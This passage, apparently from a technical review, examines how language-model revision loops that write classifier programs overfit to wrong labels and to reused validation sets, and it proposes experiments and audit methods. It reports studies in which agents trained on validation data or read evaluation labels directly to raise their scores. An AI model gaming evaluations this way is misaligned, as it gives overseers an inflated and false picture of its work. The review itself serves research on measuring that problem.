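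More recent boosting methods have stronger defences against label noise. *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (2025) presents one with guarantees for general types of label noise and limited training data. *ITBoost* (2026) reduces the influence of examples whose errors look erratic during training, which suits random noise. Systematic label errors, however, produce stable, simple patterns, as do hard examples with correct labels. According to the paper, no method can tell these apart from the data alone, without clean validation data or some other outside source.

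### Where a revising model differs from a booster

One reason not to apply the boosting results directly to loops such as LEIA and SEDI is that a language model is a kind of outside source. Another is that these loops replace the program with each draft. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) compares boosting with agents that fix software and finds that real coding loops overwrite each draft, whereas boosting keeps every component and lets them all vote. In CLIPPER, a rule fitted to a wrong label adds one vote and the earlier rules keep theirs, but in LEIA, one new condition can overrule the rest of the program, as the minimum chain length did for short fatty acids. However, a revising model can delete a bad condition in the next draft, while a booster can only outvote it.

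LEIA and SEDI also keep no weights, but a wrong label can still become more prominent. SEDI shows the model up to 10 randomly chosen false positives. If a program has 200 false positives, a wrong label among them has a 5% chance of appearing in the prompt. Once revision has cut the number to 20, the chance is 50%. This increase is about as large as the one in the boosting example, but it happens only because there are fewer other errors to show. SEDI's prompts also show only errors, whereas CLIPPER's include correctly classified examples, so the model in SEDI can't tell which correct answers a new condition would turn into errors until it gets the next score.

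Kumar and colleagues tested how much CLIPPER relies on the model's background knowledge by replacing the names of datasets, columns, classes and categories with meaningless identifiers. With 250 training examples, the average error on eight datasets rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. The model had evidently been using the names, but the effect was modest and the test did not involve deliberately wrong labels.

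Such knowledge, which a booster lacks, could help a language model resist a wrong label, such as one that classes an acid as an alkane. It can also make a wrong label easier to accept by supplying a reason for it. The argument about acidity, for example, supplied a reason to leave small amines out of the cation class.

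## What an F1 score on held-out data can and cannot reveal

The usual check for overfitting is to score the finished program on examples not used to revise it. This detects a program that has fitted chance features of its training set, such as which molecules happened to be mislabelled, because new examples will not repeat them. It does not detect a program that has fitted a labelling mistake that also appears in the held-out examples. A condition in the program that reproduces the mistake then raises the score on both sets, and the program can score higher than a correct one.

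Held-out examples usually come from the same source as the training examples, so they often contain the same systematic mistakes. Mungall and colleagues, for instance, took both from ChEBI. If ten molecules have wrong labels for the same reason, a random 80/20 split puts at least one of them in the test set 89% of the time and almost always leaves several in the training set, whereas a mistake that affects only one molecule can't be in both sets.

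In C3PO, the minimum chain length that excluded L-isoleucic acid lowered the program's F1 score on the test set, because a molecule with almost the same structure was labeled correctly there. But ChEBI counted many membrane lipids as cations. The test set presumably contained some of them, so the condition that accepts them would have raised the score on the test set as well as on the training data.

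### How a worse program gets a better score

Suppose 100 of 1,000 held-out molecules belong to a class, but the database lists only 70 of them. All the other labels are right. A correct program accepts all 100 members. Measured against the labels, it has 70 true positives, 30 false positives and no false negatives, so its F1 is 140/170, or 0.82.

A second program contains a special-case condition that excludes 25 of the 30 unlisted members, along with 5 listed members that resemble them. This program accepts 70 molecules, of which 65 are listed, so it has 65 true positives, 5 false positives and 5 false negatives. Its held-out F1 is 130/140, or 0.93, so someone choosing by held-out score would pick it over the correct program. Measured against the true labels, the correct program has an F1 of 1.0, and the second program has 0.82 because it misses 30 of the 100 members.

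The condition does not have to match the labelling mistake exactly. If a program leaves out 30 members and k of those are also missing from the database, its measured F1 is (40 + k)/70. This exceeds the correct program's 0.82 once k reaches 18, which is three fifths of the members the program leaves out.

Suppose the 30 labels are missing at random. Whatever condition the program uses on new molecules, about 30% of the members it leaves out will be unlisted, so k averages 9 and the measured F1 is about 0.70. The correct program still scores 0.82, so the two programs are ranked correctly even though both scores are too low.

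The table also shows the scores each program would get on a training set of the same size and composition. In both lower rows, the model found a condition that excludes 25 unlisted and 5 listed training molecules.

| | F1 on training labels | F1 on held-out labels | True F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Program fitted to random omissions | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Program fitted to systematic omissions | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.82 |

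A researcher who saw F1 drop from 0.93 to 0.70 would know that something had gone wrong. The program in the bottom row shows no such drop, and it scores higher than the correct program on both sets. The researcher could find out that it is the worse program only by scoring both programs on a test set with checked labels.

When labels are missing at random, F1 ranks programs correctly only on average, and in small classes chance can easily change the order. For example, a class with 50 members has about ten in C3PO's test set. If three of those ten are missing their labels at random, a program that leaves out three of the ten gets a higher F1 score than the correct program whenever at least two of the three it leaves out are unlabeled. This happens 18% of the time.

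Missing labels also favour strict programs, because accepting a member whose label is missing counts as an error. Suppose a lenient program accepts 95 of the 100 members and 20 non-members, while a strict one accepts 78 members and no non-members. With correct labels, the lenient program has a slightly higher F1, 0.884 against 0.876. If 30% of the members lose their labels at random, the F1 calculated from expected counts is 0.72 for the lenient program and 0.74 for the strict one. The correct program still scores higher than both, but a revision loop usually has to choose between imperfect programs.

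### The correlation of 0.91 in C3PO

Mungall and colleagues found that a class's training F1 strongly predicted its test F1, with a correlation of 0.91 across classes. The ensemble's average F1 was 0.465 on the training set and 0.469 on the test set. For glycerophosphocholines, the best program scored 0.974 in training and 0.970 in testing. So the programs do not seem to have memorised many individual training molecules, even though the ensemble consists of the programs with the highest training scores, and selecting on training score tends to favour programs that memorise.

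The correlation is weaker evidence of this than the averages are. It compares classes with each other, and much of it probably comes from some classes, such as triglycerides, being easy and others, such as many terpenoids, being hard. If every test score had been 0.1 lower, the correlation would still have been 0.91.

Both sets of labels come from ChEBI, so neither figure measures how often the programs are right about chemistry. A program that has learned one of ChEBI's systematic mistakes will score about as well on one set as on the other. The program in the bottom row of the table, which scores 0.93 on both, would fit the correlation perfectly. Mungall and colleagues say that label errors confound both the training and the evaluation. The 0.91 correlation is evidence that a program's training score predicts how well it will agree with other ChEBI labels of similar quality.

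Mungall and colleagues suggest using the training score to filter out classes whose programs are likely to do badly. They also propose attaching a confidence to each answer. For a "yes" it is the program's precision, and for a "no" it is the share of the program's rejections that the labels support.

In the invented example, a "yes" from the correct program would come with a confidence of 70%, although all its acceptances are right. The program fitted to systematic omissions would get 93% for a "yes" and 99.5% for a "no", but 30 of its 930 rejections are wrong, so the confidence for a "no" should be 96.8%. A chemist who looked up one of the 30 missing members would get a wrong "no" with a stated confidence of 99.5%.

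### Reusing one validation set

Each program in these examples is scored against the held-out labels once. Systems such as RuleChef and ScaFE reuse the same validation set after every revision, which creates another problem even when all the labels are correct.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes three sources of false gains. Picking the best of several candidates favours those that were lucky on the evaluation set. Testing over many rounds makes a lucky score more likely. Later candidates also depend on how earlier ones scored on the same examples, which is known as adaptive overfitting. Standard statistical corrections for the number of tests assume that nobody chose the candidates using earlier results on the evaluation data.

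An extreme case shows why the dependence matters. Suppose the labels of 1,000 validation examples are coin flips, so no program has a true accuracy above 50%. If someone writes 100 programs that guess at random, the best of them will score about 54% by luck. Using only the 100 scores, and without seeing any labels, the author can get a higher score by reversing the answers of every program that scored below 50% and then letting all 100 programs vote on each example. The combined program will score about 60% on the validation set and still 50% on new examples.

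One defence is to reveal less about holdout scores. In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout, which compares a program's score on the training data with its score on the holdout. If the two are close, the user gets only the training score. Otherwise, the user gets the holdout score with random noise added. The same year, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed the Ladder for competition leaderboards. It releases a new, rounded score only when a submission clearly beats the best one so far.

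*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) uses a stricter version in which the agent learns only whether each submission improved on its previous best. Once the training data and the agent's random choices are fixed, its next program depends only on the sequence of yes-or-no answers so far. Each possible sequence therefore leads to a program that could in principle have been written before the validation set existed. Ordinary statistics apply to each of those programs, and the guarantee follows from correcting for how many there are.

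The first submission always counts as an improvement, so with at most T submissions there are N = C(T − 1, j − 1) possible sequences up to the j-th improvement, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With n validation examples, the measured error rate at that point is within

√[ln(2N/δ) / (2n)]

of the true rate, except with probability δ. Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 submissions and seven improvements and divided a total δ of 5% equally among the seven. With 5,000 examples, the margin is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. With 100 examples, it would be 17 points even at the first. The "true rate" in this theorem is the rate of disagreement with an unlimited supply of labels from the same source, so the guarantee does not cover mistakes that the source makes consistently.

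### How much agents overfit in practice

The coin-flip example takes deliberate effort, and an agent trying to improve a program may not do anything like it. Most of the evidence comes from agents that build machine-learning models. These agents usually choose a training method and let it fit the data rather than write the classification rules themselves.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports a widely cited figure from 2025 experiments with AIRA-dojo, an agent that entered past contests from Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site. Choosing the final submission by test score instead of validation score raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. This increase is an upper limit on what a better choice could have gained, and not all of it comes from overfitting to the validation set, because choosing by test score also benefits from luck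 on the test set.

When the same data are used to choose a program and to score it, luck can account for much of the apparent gain. *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) had coding agents write game-playing programs, then compared the version each agent delivered with the best version it had written along the way. When the best version was chosen and scored on the same game instances, its median gain over the delivered version was 0.05 on the paper's scale. When it was chosen on one half of the instances and scored on the other, the median gain fell to 0.01.

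Hambardzumyan and colleagues then tested whether overfitting was the cause. When their agent made its own validation splits and reported its own scores, its results peaked and then got worse, as in earlier work. Next, they fixed the split in advance, hid the evaluation labels and did the scoring outside the agent's control. After 72 hours, the agent's average leaderboard position was the 76th percentile, compared with the 56th without these measures.

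Hambardzumyan and colleagues also kept back a set of labels that the agent's search never used. Choosing the final program on this set made little difference, though it should have given clearly better results if the agent had overfitted the examples guiding its search. They attribute most of the earlier decline to "evaluation noise", meaning lucky splits and faulty scoring code. They introduced the measures together, so the comparison does not show which one helped most. Their choices were still about four percentile points below the best possible ones. A fixed, carefully run evaluation removes the variation between splits, but it does not remove label noise, because the wrong labels are still in the data.

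Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, directly measured the gap between validation and test improvements for six agents on 18 research tasks. They ran each agent three times per task, for 324 runs of 100 experiments each. The gap is the absolute difference between the two improvements over the starting code, each expressed as a fraction of the full range of the task's metric. The average gap was between 0.025 and 0.045 depending on the agent, and the average test improvement was between 0.13 and 0.19, so the gap was roughly 13 to 30% of the improvement. Because the gap is an absolute difference, it also includes cases where the test result was better than the validation result. Runs with larger gaps did not do significantly better or worse on the final test.

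Overfitting can affect many individual decisions and still do little to the final score. Sun and colleagues had a small language model adjust a conventional classifier for 200 rounds, with up to eight proposals per round. In one version, the system always accepted the proposal with the largest gain on the same 2,000 evaluation examples. Over 30 runs it accepted about 390 changes, and 75 of them brought no improvement on 50,000 fresh examples. Yet the final classifiers were 7.04 percentage points more accurate than the starting one, and the reused set overstated this gain by only 0.43 points. With 10,000 evaluation examples, the overstatement fell to 0.15 points, though there were still 71 false improvements. (A stricter rule for accepting changes removed them.)

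Huang and Xiao found a much larger effect in one experiment. Its setup is closer to revising classifier programs than the others are, because the agents wrote ordinary code that runs without a language model. They paused an agent partway through its work and ran two copies from that point. One copy kept the validation cases it had been using, and the other got fresh ones. Both final programs then played the same hidden set of 80 game instances.

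With Claude Fable 5, fresh cases led to a better program in all nine pairs that finished, out of twelve started. The average gain was 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 20.1). Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear benefit. Opus 5 was already winning nearly every game when the copies split, and some copies of Sonnet 5 never used the validation tool. One model in one game is weak evidence, but the result is plausible for small validation sets. Agents in this study typically ran their last check on 6 to 138 game instances, depending on the model, and most sessions ended without testing the program on any new ones. Many chemical classes have similarly few members to test on.

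### The compression study

Bertran and colleagues make the strongest case that ordinary research overfits less than theory allows. They start from two earlier findings about human researchers. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks and found that accuracy dropped, but improvements on the old sets largely carried over to the new ones. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues studied more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting to the public leaderboards.

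A possible reason is that successful methods are simple to describe. A researcher may see hundreds of validation scores, but what survives is often a short list of familiar choices, and a short description has little room for peculiarities of the validation set. Bertran and colleagues tested this on eight tasks, including image classification, language modelling and predicting income from census data. The procedure was as follows:

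1. An agent based on Claude Opus, the explorer, repeatedly edits a training script and gets a validation score for each attempt, for up to several hundred attempts.
2. Each time the score reaches a new high, another agent summarises the method in at most 32 or 64 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).
3. A fresh agent, the reproducer, gets only this summary, some starter code and the training data. It builds a model without any access to the validation set or the explorer's code.
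4. The researchers compare the two models' validation scores.

With a 32-token summary, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's score, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. The three failures were on image tasks, where the summary left out necessary details. With an empty summary, reproducers only matched the explorer's first attempt, so the improvements depended on information in the summaries. In one language-modelling run, a 16-token summary was enough to reproduce a method with about 30 custom settings, but an 8-token summary was not.

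Bertran and colleagues also repeated the search with yes-or-no feedback instead of scores. On held-out data, the explorers did as well as before or slightly better in all eight tasks. On the five classification tasks, validation and held-out accuracy differed by at most 1.9 percentage points, within the margins the theory guarantees. These validation sets had at least 5,000 examples each, so the result may not extend to a rare class with a dozen examples.

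To check that the test could fail, they then provoked overfitting by giving explorers the validation examples and telling them to maximise the validation score above all else. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one, usually because the agent had trained on the validation data. Reproducers with 128-token summaries matched none of these 38 inflated scores and also fell short in 6 of the other 64 cases. *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents read the evaluation labels directly in 403 of 1,326 runs. Those agents were exploiting access to the answers, which is a different problem from adapting to repeated scores.

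The compression argument doesn't fully apply to classifier programs. The summaries in the study describe how to train a model, and training fills in the details. In a classifier program, the agent writes the details as thresholds and exceptions. So 32 tokens might be too few to describe a correct program for a complicated class, but more than enough for one that has learned a systematic labelling mistake. For example, "positive charge, or a phosphatidylcholine" describes much of what the cation program learned. A reproducer with ChEBI's training labels could rebuild that rule and get a similar score, because its training data and the validation set contain the same mistake.

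The study includes some label noise but does not isolate its effect. One task used synthetic gene-expression data with 8% label noise, and all of its summaries reproduced the explorer's results, but Bertran and colleagues did not run the same task with clean labels for comparison. In the provoked-overfitting test, they also added wrong labels to an image task, but they changed the instructions, the access and the size of the validation set at the same time.

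## Whether further revision helps on unseen data

Several research groups have compared programs before and after extra revision, using examples not used in the revision. The results range from large gains to small losses. Gains tend to be largest when the feedback can supply information the first program lacked, and small or absent when the program already had it. None of the studies of classifier programs measured how many of the labels they used were wrong, so the research provides much less evidence about the harm wrong labels do than about when revision helps in general.

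### When the feedback supplies missing rules

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, studied revision on tasks where most of the feedback is correct because fixed rules determine the right answers. Two of the tasks involve ordinary Python code, though not classifiers. In one, the model improves a four-line function that converts durations to seconds. At first the function handles only inputs with a single unit, such as "90s", and the model has to learn from its failures that people also write "1h 30m". The model can make up to 11 revisions, and the study tests the result on 24 separate inputs.

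Yang and Shi had the model either edit the best version so far or start again from the original each time, with the same number of attempts for both methods. Across seven tasks, five of which involved revising prompts instead of code, editing the best version raised held-out accuracy by an average of 0.238 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tasks favour this method because most of the starting versions were deliberately written without rules that the model can learn only from feedback.

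Part of the gain came from turnover in the list of failures. In the simplest setting, the model saw at most four failures at a time, but new ones replaced those it fixed, so it gradually saw many more kinds of input. This turnover also makes wrong labels more prominent in the list as a program improves.

Aldeia and colleagues also found large gains where the model started with little information. For treatment-resistant high blood pressure, they compared programs revised with SEDI against zero-shot programs, which the model (GPT-4o) writes without feedback. A physician labelled the patients from their charts, and a second physician reviewed unclear cases. Of the 300 patients in the final test, 73 had the condition, so random guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.24.

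When the prompt only named the condition and listed all 300-plus columns in the records, revision raised AUPRC from 0.61 to 0.86. When the prompt instead gave a written definition of the condition and listed only the relevant columns, the zero-shot program scored 0.71, and revision raised this to 0.79. Each figure describes a single program picked from many training runs, so the figures don't show how much results vary between programs. The 90% confidence intervals for 0.71 and 0.79 overlap. The interval for the 0.61 program has no width, which is implausible for a sample of 300 patients, so the size of the larger gain is also uncertain.

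Aldeia and colleagues ran the same comparison on labels computed by fixed rules, such as counting a patient as hypertensive after two diagnosis codes. They report that, with the minimal prompt, revision improved or at least did not harm the programs of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on both kinds of label. The older GPT-3.5-turbo gained substantially on only two of the six targets, both with computed labels. For several targets, including a written definition in the first prompt helped more than up to ten rounds of revision.

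A difference between the results on physicians' labels and on computed labels could come from label noise, since physicians make mistakes and computed labels follow their rule exactly. It could also arise because a fixed rule is much easier to express in code than a physician's judgement.

### Revising a program that already knows the rules

In RuleChef's experiment on court decisions, revision greatly raised the score on one kind of detail and lowered it on another. Kovács and colleagues scored fixed-format details, such as dates, separately from details defined by meaning, such as names and organisations. The rules that the model wrote in a single pass had an F1 of 74.2 (out of 100) on fixed-format details and 7.4 on details defined by meaning. The model then revised its rules in response to errors, with no held-out check on the revisions. F1 rose to 38.2 on details defined by meaning but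 fell to 63.2 on fixed-format details.

Repeated runs differ by about 3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 11-point drop. The model could already recognize dates before it was given any examples. According to Kovács and colleagues, unchecked revision drifts toward patterns that fit the failures the model was given. With the held-out check on, the scores were 83.5 and 44.4. The labels came from human annotators, and the experiment did not measure or vary their error rate. Wrong labels may have contributed to the drop, but a pattern can also fit a correctly labelled example too closely.

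Revision produced no measurable improvement in ExecJudges, a system by Agichtein and colleagues in which a model writes programs that grade documents for relevance. The team measured the programs' agreement with assessors at NIST, the US standards institute, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Adding 16 labelled passages per topic to the first prompt did help, raising alpha from 0.613 to 0.756 on search topics from 2019. Gains were similar for 2020 and 2021, so the model clearly learned something general from those passages.

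Next, the model saw which of the 16 passages its program had graded wrongly and revised the program. Errors on those passages fell from 9–12% to 3–4%. On other passages, alpha changed by +0.002, −0.005 and +0.006 in the three years. For comparison, two programs written independently from the same prompt can differ by up to 0.024 in alpha. The model had few errors to correct, since an error rate of 9–12% on 16 passages means fewer than two errors per topic.

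Agichtein and colleagues suggest that corrections fitted to a few errors do not generalise. A program that learned an assessor's consistent habit, even a mistaken one, should have agreed better with that assessor's other grades. The corrections therefore seem to have captured details of individual passages. Some of the grades for those passages may have been wrong and others just unusual, but nobody checked them.

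They tried several other corrections, all of which changed something that many topics share:

- Each program answers a few yes-or-no questions about a passage, and shared code turns the answers into a grade. The model revised this code using 57 topics. Over four rounds, alpha on 37 other topics changed by between −0.014 and +0.003.
- The model revised a block of guidance in its own prompt. Only one round stayed within the length limit, and it lowered alpha on the held-out topics by 0.010.
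- The model wrote grading guidelines for each year after studying 10 labelled topics. Alpha on other topics fell by 0.017 for 2019 and 0.037 for 2021. The confidence interval for the second figure excludes zero.
- The researchers fitted a new rule for turning answers into grades, which lost 0.02 to 0.05 on topics outside the fitting data.

Yang and Shi saw the same contrast when they added one sentence to the instructions telling the model to copy facts from the feedback into the prompt it was revising. Accuracy rose from 0.372 to 0.856 on a task where the category names appeared only in the feedback, but fell by 0.061 on a task where the starting prompt already listed every category.

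Further fitting after the language model has finished can also help or hurt. Aldeia and colleagues adjusted the constants in two finished programs with a numerical optimiser to maximise AUPRC on training patients. On the 300 unseen patients, the program written from the full definition improved from 0.79 to 0.85, while the one written from the minimal prompt fell from 0.86 to 0.74.

Even the improved program contains a rule with no basis in the definition of resistant hypertension. It roughly halves the probability for patients who have both a potassium prescription and a diagnosis of low potassium. An earlier version did almost the opposite, halving the probability for patients with no potassium prescriptions. Aldeia and colleagues think the final rule probably reflects a bias in how the study sampled its patients. If so, it may have raised the test score too, because the 300 test patients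 came from the same study.

### More attempts and a higher threshold

Mungall and colleagues ran LEIA on o3-mini and GPT-4o, using both its ordinary and stricter limits on attempts and training F1. The table gives test-set scores. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes, while micro F1 pools the decisions for all classes before calculating one score, so classes with many errors weigh more heavily.

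| Model | Limits | Macro F1 | Micro F1 | Micro precision | Micro recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 4 attempts, 0.8 | 0.346 | 0.156 | 0.085 | 0.890 |
| o3-mini | 6 attempts, 0.9 | 0.384 | 0.201 | 0.114 | 0.856 |
| GPT-4o | 4 attempts, 0.8 | 0.191 | 0.125 | 0.068 | 0.788 |
| GPT-4o | 6 attempts, 0.9 | 0.198 | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.695 |

The stricter setting raised both macro and micro F1 for o3-mini. For GPT-4o, macro F1 barely changed and micro F1 fell. Each result comes from a single run that began with newly written programs, so part of every difference is due to chance. The stricter setting also raised the attempt limit and the threshold at the same time. The higher attempt limit allows more revisions of programs that never reach 0.8, while the higher threshold requires more revision of programs that score between 0.8 and 0.9.

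At least some classes had wrong labels, at an unknown rate, and the test labels came from the same database. But a micro precision of 0.085 means that about eleven of every twelve acceptances had no supporting label, far more than gaps in ChEBI could plausibly explain. Most of the feedback must therefore have been about real mistakes, so a capable model should benefit from more attempts.

Wrong labels are more dangerous for programs that are already good, such as one with a training F1 of 0.85. The ordinary setting accepts that program, but the stricter one returns it to the model for revision. Mungall and colleagues do not give separate results for classes with such programs, and an average over 346 classes could easily hide a loss in those classes.

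Kovács and colleagues also compared a three-round run with an eight-round run, using a version of RuleChef in which a second model reads the scores and steers the revisions. The held-out check stayed on. The longer run raised F1 on names and organisations from 35.9 to 47.8. On fixed-format details, F1 rose from 80.9 to 81.7, which is within the usual variation between runs. The longer run also ended with fewer rules, 9 instead of 21.

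### Adding rules instead of rewriting the program

CLIPPER keeps its existing rules and adds new ones. Kumar and colleagues compared it with a one-shot version, in which the same model writes the whole classifier at once. They used seven datasets, with tasks such as predicting whether a customer will leave a phone company, and repeated each test with ten different training samples.

| Training examples | One rule at a time, error | One-shot, error |
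|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24.8% | 25.4% |
| 250 | 23.2% | 23.9% |
| 600 | 22.8% | 24.1% |
| 1,200 | 22.4% | 24.8% |
| 2,000 | 22.2% | 24.2% |

The gap is widest with plenty of data, partly because the one-shot model is given at most 100 examples, while CLIPPER draws a new sample for each rule. Kumar and colleagues note that the one-shot version also differs in how much computation it uses and how it handles rejected code. If its single program fails the acceptance test, only the default rule remains.

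They also replaced boosting with an older method called set covering, which removes every example that a rule covers and looks for the next rule among the rest. The errors were nearly the same, 22.5% with 1,200 examples and 22.4% with 2,000. Building the classifier in pieces therefore seems to matter more than concentrating on misclassified examples. Set covering could help when the database wrongly lists a true member as a non-member, because it discards that molecule as soon as a correct rule covers it, whereas boosting gives it more weight. It offers no such protection against non-members listed as members, because correct rules never cover them.

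Kumar and colleagues neither added label errors nor estimated how many their datasets contained. But many of the outcomes in those datasets are partly unpredictable. Two customers with identical records can make different choices, and the less likely choice looks much like a random label error to a learner. Adding rules still improved the results, with cross-validation limiting the number of rounds. This is mildly reassuring about random errors, but it doesn't show how systematic errors would affect revision.

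General-purpose coding agents, which can revise their work freely, had mixed results on the same datasets. With 250 training examples, OpenAI's Codex running its Sol model had an error of 22.9%, and Claude Code with Opus 5 had 23.0%. A small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had 26.8% when it worked freely and 23.5% inside CLIPPER. The agents often wrote search algorithms to find rules, so these figures do not isolate the effect of revision.

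In one comparison, CLIPPER and RuleChef both used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to sort customers' questions to a bank into five topics. With 200 training questions, CLIPPER had an error of 8.0% and RuleChef 39.7%. After its first rounds of revision, RuleChef usually replaced its initial rules with one broad pattern per topic instead of accumulating exceptions, and its rules labelled only about half of the test questions. The choice of model may matter. In Kovács and colleagues' own test with Kimi K2, a larger model, RuleChef produced 126 rules for this task, with a precision of 97.6% and a recall of 61.0%.

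### An experiment with known label errors

To measure the harm from wrong labels, researchers would have to put known errors into the training labels, run a revision loop, and score the resulting programs on correct labels. A limited search found no experiment that does this for classifier programs.

The closest work concerns smaller rule-finding tasks. In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023), a model proposes a rule, sees the examples the rule fails on and revises it. One version of the task includes noisy examples. *Patterns Over Principles* (2025) proposes a method for finding rules when some examples are wrong. The model drafts one rule from the full set of examples and several from random subsets, some of which may contain no errors. It then revises the rules in response to their failures.

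The basic design is already common in research on neural networks. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Label Learning for Program Understanding* (2023) corrupts the training labels and keeps the validation and test labels clean. It also considers the case where all three sets contain the same kind of noise, as they often do in practice. For classifier programs, a suitable experiment could go as follows:

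1. Choose classes that a short reference program can define exactly, such as molecules with a positive charge, and use that program to label every example correctly.
2. Make several copies of the training labels. Leave one correct. In another, hide 10% of the members at random. In a third, hide the same number of members but choose ones that share a feature, such as low weight.
3. Start every run from the same first program and allow a fixed number of revisions, without stopping early. Save each version, and repeat the runs many times because the model's output varies.
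4. Score every version on correct test labels, and again on test labels with the same kind of errors as the training labels.
5. Include a control in which the model has the same number of attempts but goes back to the first program for each one, as in Yang and Shi's comparison. This separates the effect of building on earlier revisions from that of having more tries.

Let F(k) be the true F1 after k revisions with correct training labels, and G(k) the true F1 after k revisions with wrong ones. Both runs start from the same program, so F(0) = G(0), and the harm done by the wrong labels after k revisions is F(k) − G(k), averaged over the repeated runs. If F(k) falls as k grows, the revision loop is overfitting even without label noise. None of the existing studies can separate this overfitting from the harm done by wrong labels.

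The number of wrong labels has to be proportional to the size of the class. C3PO's training set has about 142,000 structures, and a typical class has around 70 members. Flipping 1% of all labels at random would add about 1,400 false members, about 20 times the number of real ones. The test set also needs far more than a dozen members per class, or a single molecule could noticeably change the result.

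Two existing datasets would allow easier, partial tests. Mungall and colleagues saved every version of every C3PO program, along with the feedback the model received. For cations, anyone could recompute the correct labels from the structures and check whether each revision made the program more or less accurate. This would show what happened in only one class, and there would be no run on correct labels for comparison.

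Aldeia and colleagues have both computed labels and labels from physicians' chart review for the same patients, but they treated the two sets as separate tasks. Researchers with access to the records could revise a program against labels from the two-code rule for hypertension and score each version against the physicians' labels. The rule's mistakes are systematic and come from real medical records, so this would test the kind of label error that is hardest to detect with an ordinary held-out score.

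## How to detect the problem in code, score histories and explanations

A reviewer can check a single program for rules fitted to wrong labels without correcting the whole dataset. The evidence is in the code, the scores and sizes of earlier versions, and the explanations from the model and the program. This evidence rarely proves that a label is wrong, but it can narrow thousands of labels to a handful worth looking up.

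### Removing one condition at a time

The obvious start is to read the code next to the definition of the class. Conditions that the definition does not imply are suspicious, and so are numerical limits with no stated reason and exceptions for single named examples, such as manganese in the cation program. But the code alone does not show which examples a condition affects. A removal test does:

1. List every condition, splitting compound ones into their parts. Next to each, write the words of the definition that require it, or "none".
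2. Disable one condition, leave the rest of the program alone, and run it on all the training examples.
3. List the examples whose result changes, with their labels. Restore the condition and go on to the next one.
4. If a condition changes only a few results, check each of those labels against a source other than the database. If it changes many results and has no basis in the definition, check a random sample.

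For a numerical limit, it also helps to move the limit up and down a little and see which examples lie next to it.

Suppose a program for alkanes agrees with every label in a training set that lists 50 of them. The test might give these invented results:

| Condition | Basis in the definition | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Only carbon and hydrogen | Yes | Accepts 212 labelled non-members |
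| No rings | Yes | Accepts 38 labelled non-members |
| Not exactly 11 carbons | None | Accepts 1 labelled non-member |
| At most 40 carbons | None | No change |

The molecule in the third row is undecane, a plain chain of 11 carbons, so its label is wrong. Removing the condition still lowers the training F1 from 1 to 100/101, or 0.99, so the reviewer has to check the label rather than keep every condition that helps the score. The 40-carbon limit has no effect on the training set, so no label there supports it, but it would reject longer alkanes in other data.

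Older research on decision trees, where each path works like a rule, gives some support for concentrating on narrow conditions. Weiss and Hirsh (1998), in *The Problem with Noise and Small Disjuncts*, trained trees on 200 chess endgame positions at a time. Rules that correctly classified 40 or fewer test positions covered only 5% of the positions but accounted for half of the errors. When they made 10% of the labels wrong at random, rules that correctly classified 100 or fewer covered three times as many positions as before.

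Narrow rules are often right, though, and Weiss and Hirsh found that dropping them all would reduce accuracy too much. In one dataset that Weiss describes in *The Impact of Small Disjuncts on Classifier Learning*, the narrowest rules, which each correctly classified fewer than ten training examples, still correctly classified about three quarters of the test examples they covered. Weiss thinks that learners do badly on noisy data partly because they can't tell genuine exceptions from noise. A reviewer can do this more easily by looking up the example.

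The removal test can also miss bad conditions. If two conditions reject the same molecule, removing either one alone changes nothing, so it helps to remove suspicious conditions in pairs as well. A condition fitted to a systematic mistake may also change hundreds of results. For example, the rule that accepted membrane lipids as cations would pass any filter for narrow conditions, and only comparing it with the definition would catch it.

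### Plotting scores against code size

It is easier to judge a condition if the reviewer knows what happened to the scores when the model added it. This takes three numbers for every revision: training F1, validation F1 and the size of the code. A revision needs a closer look if the code grew and validation F1 did not. Here is an invented history:

| Revision | Training F1 | Validation F1 | Conditions in the code |
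|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 11 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 13 |

Revision 2 more than doubled the number of conditions but improved only the training score. Agichtein and colleagues saw a similar pattern, in which corrections removed most of the errors on 16 passages but barely changed agreement on the others. The six conditions that revision 2 added are the first to put through the removal test.

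Revision 3 looks sound, but it would look the same if its two new conditions reproduced a systematic labeling mistake found in both sets. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) also points out this danger.

Scores are also noisy for small classes. When a class has a dozen members in the validation set, one molecule can move F1 by about 0.04, so a single revision without improvement means little. *RLIE* (2025) describes a system in which a language model writes rules and a statistical model weighs them. The system stops revising when validation performance has failed to improve by a set margin for several rounds in a row, or after a maximum number of rounds.

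Lines of code are a crude measure of size, because comments and formatting count as much as logic. Mungall and colleagues also counted the distinct functions a program calls, its chemical search patterns and its return points, which roughly track the number of branches. By these measures, o3-mini wrote the most complex programs and GPT-4o some of the simplest, yet o3-mini also had the best F1 of any single model. A long program is therefore not suspicious in itself, and it is more useful to compare it with its own earlier versions.

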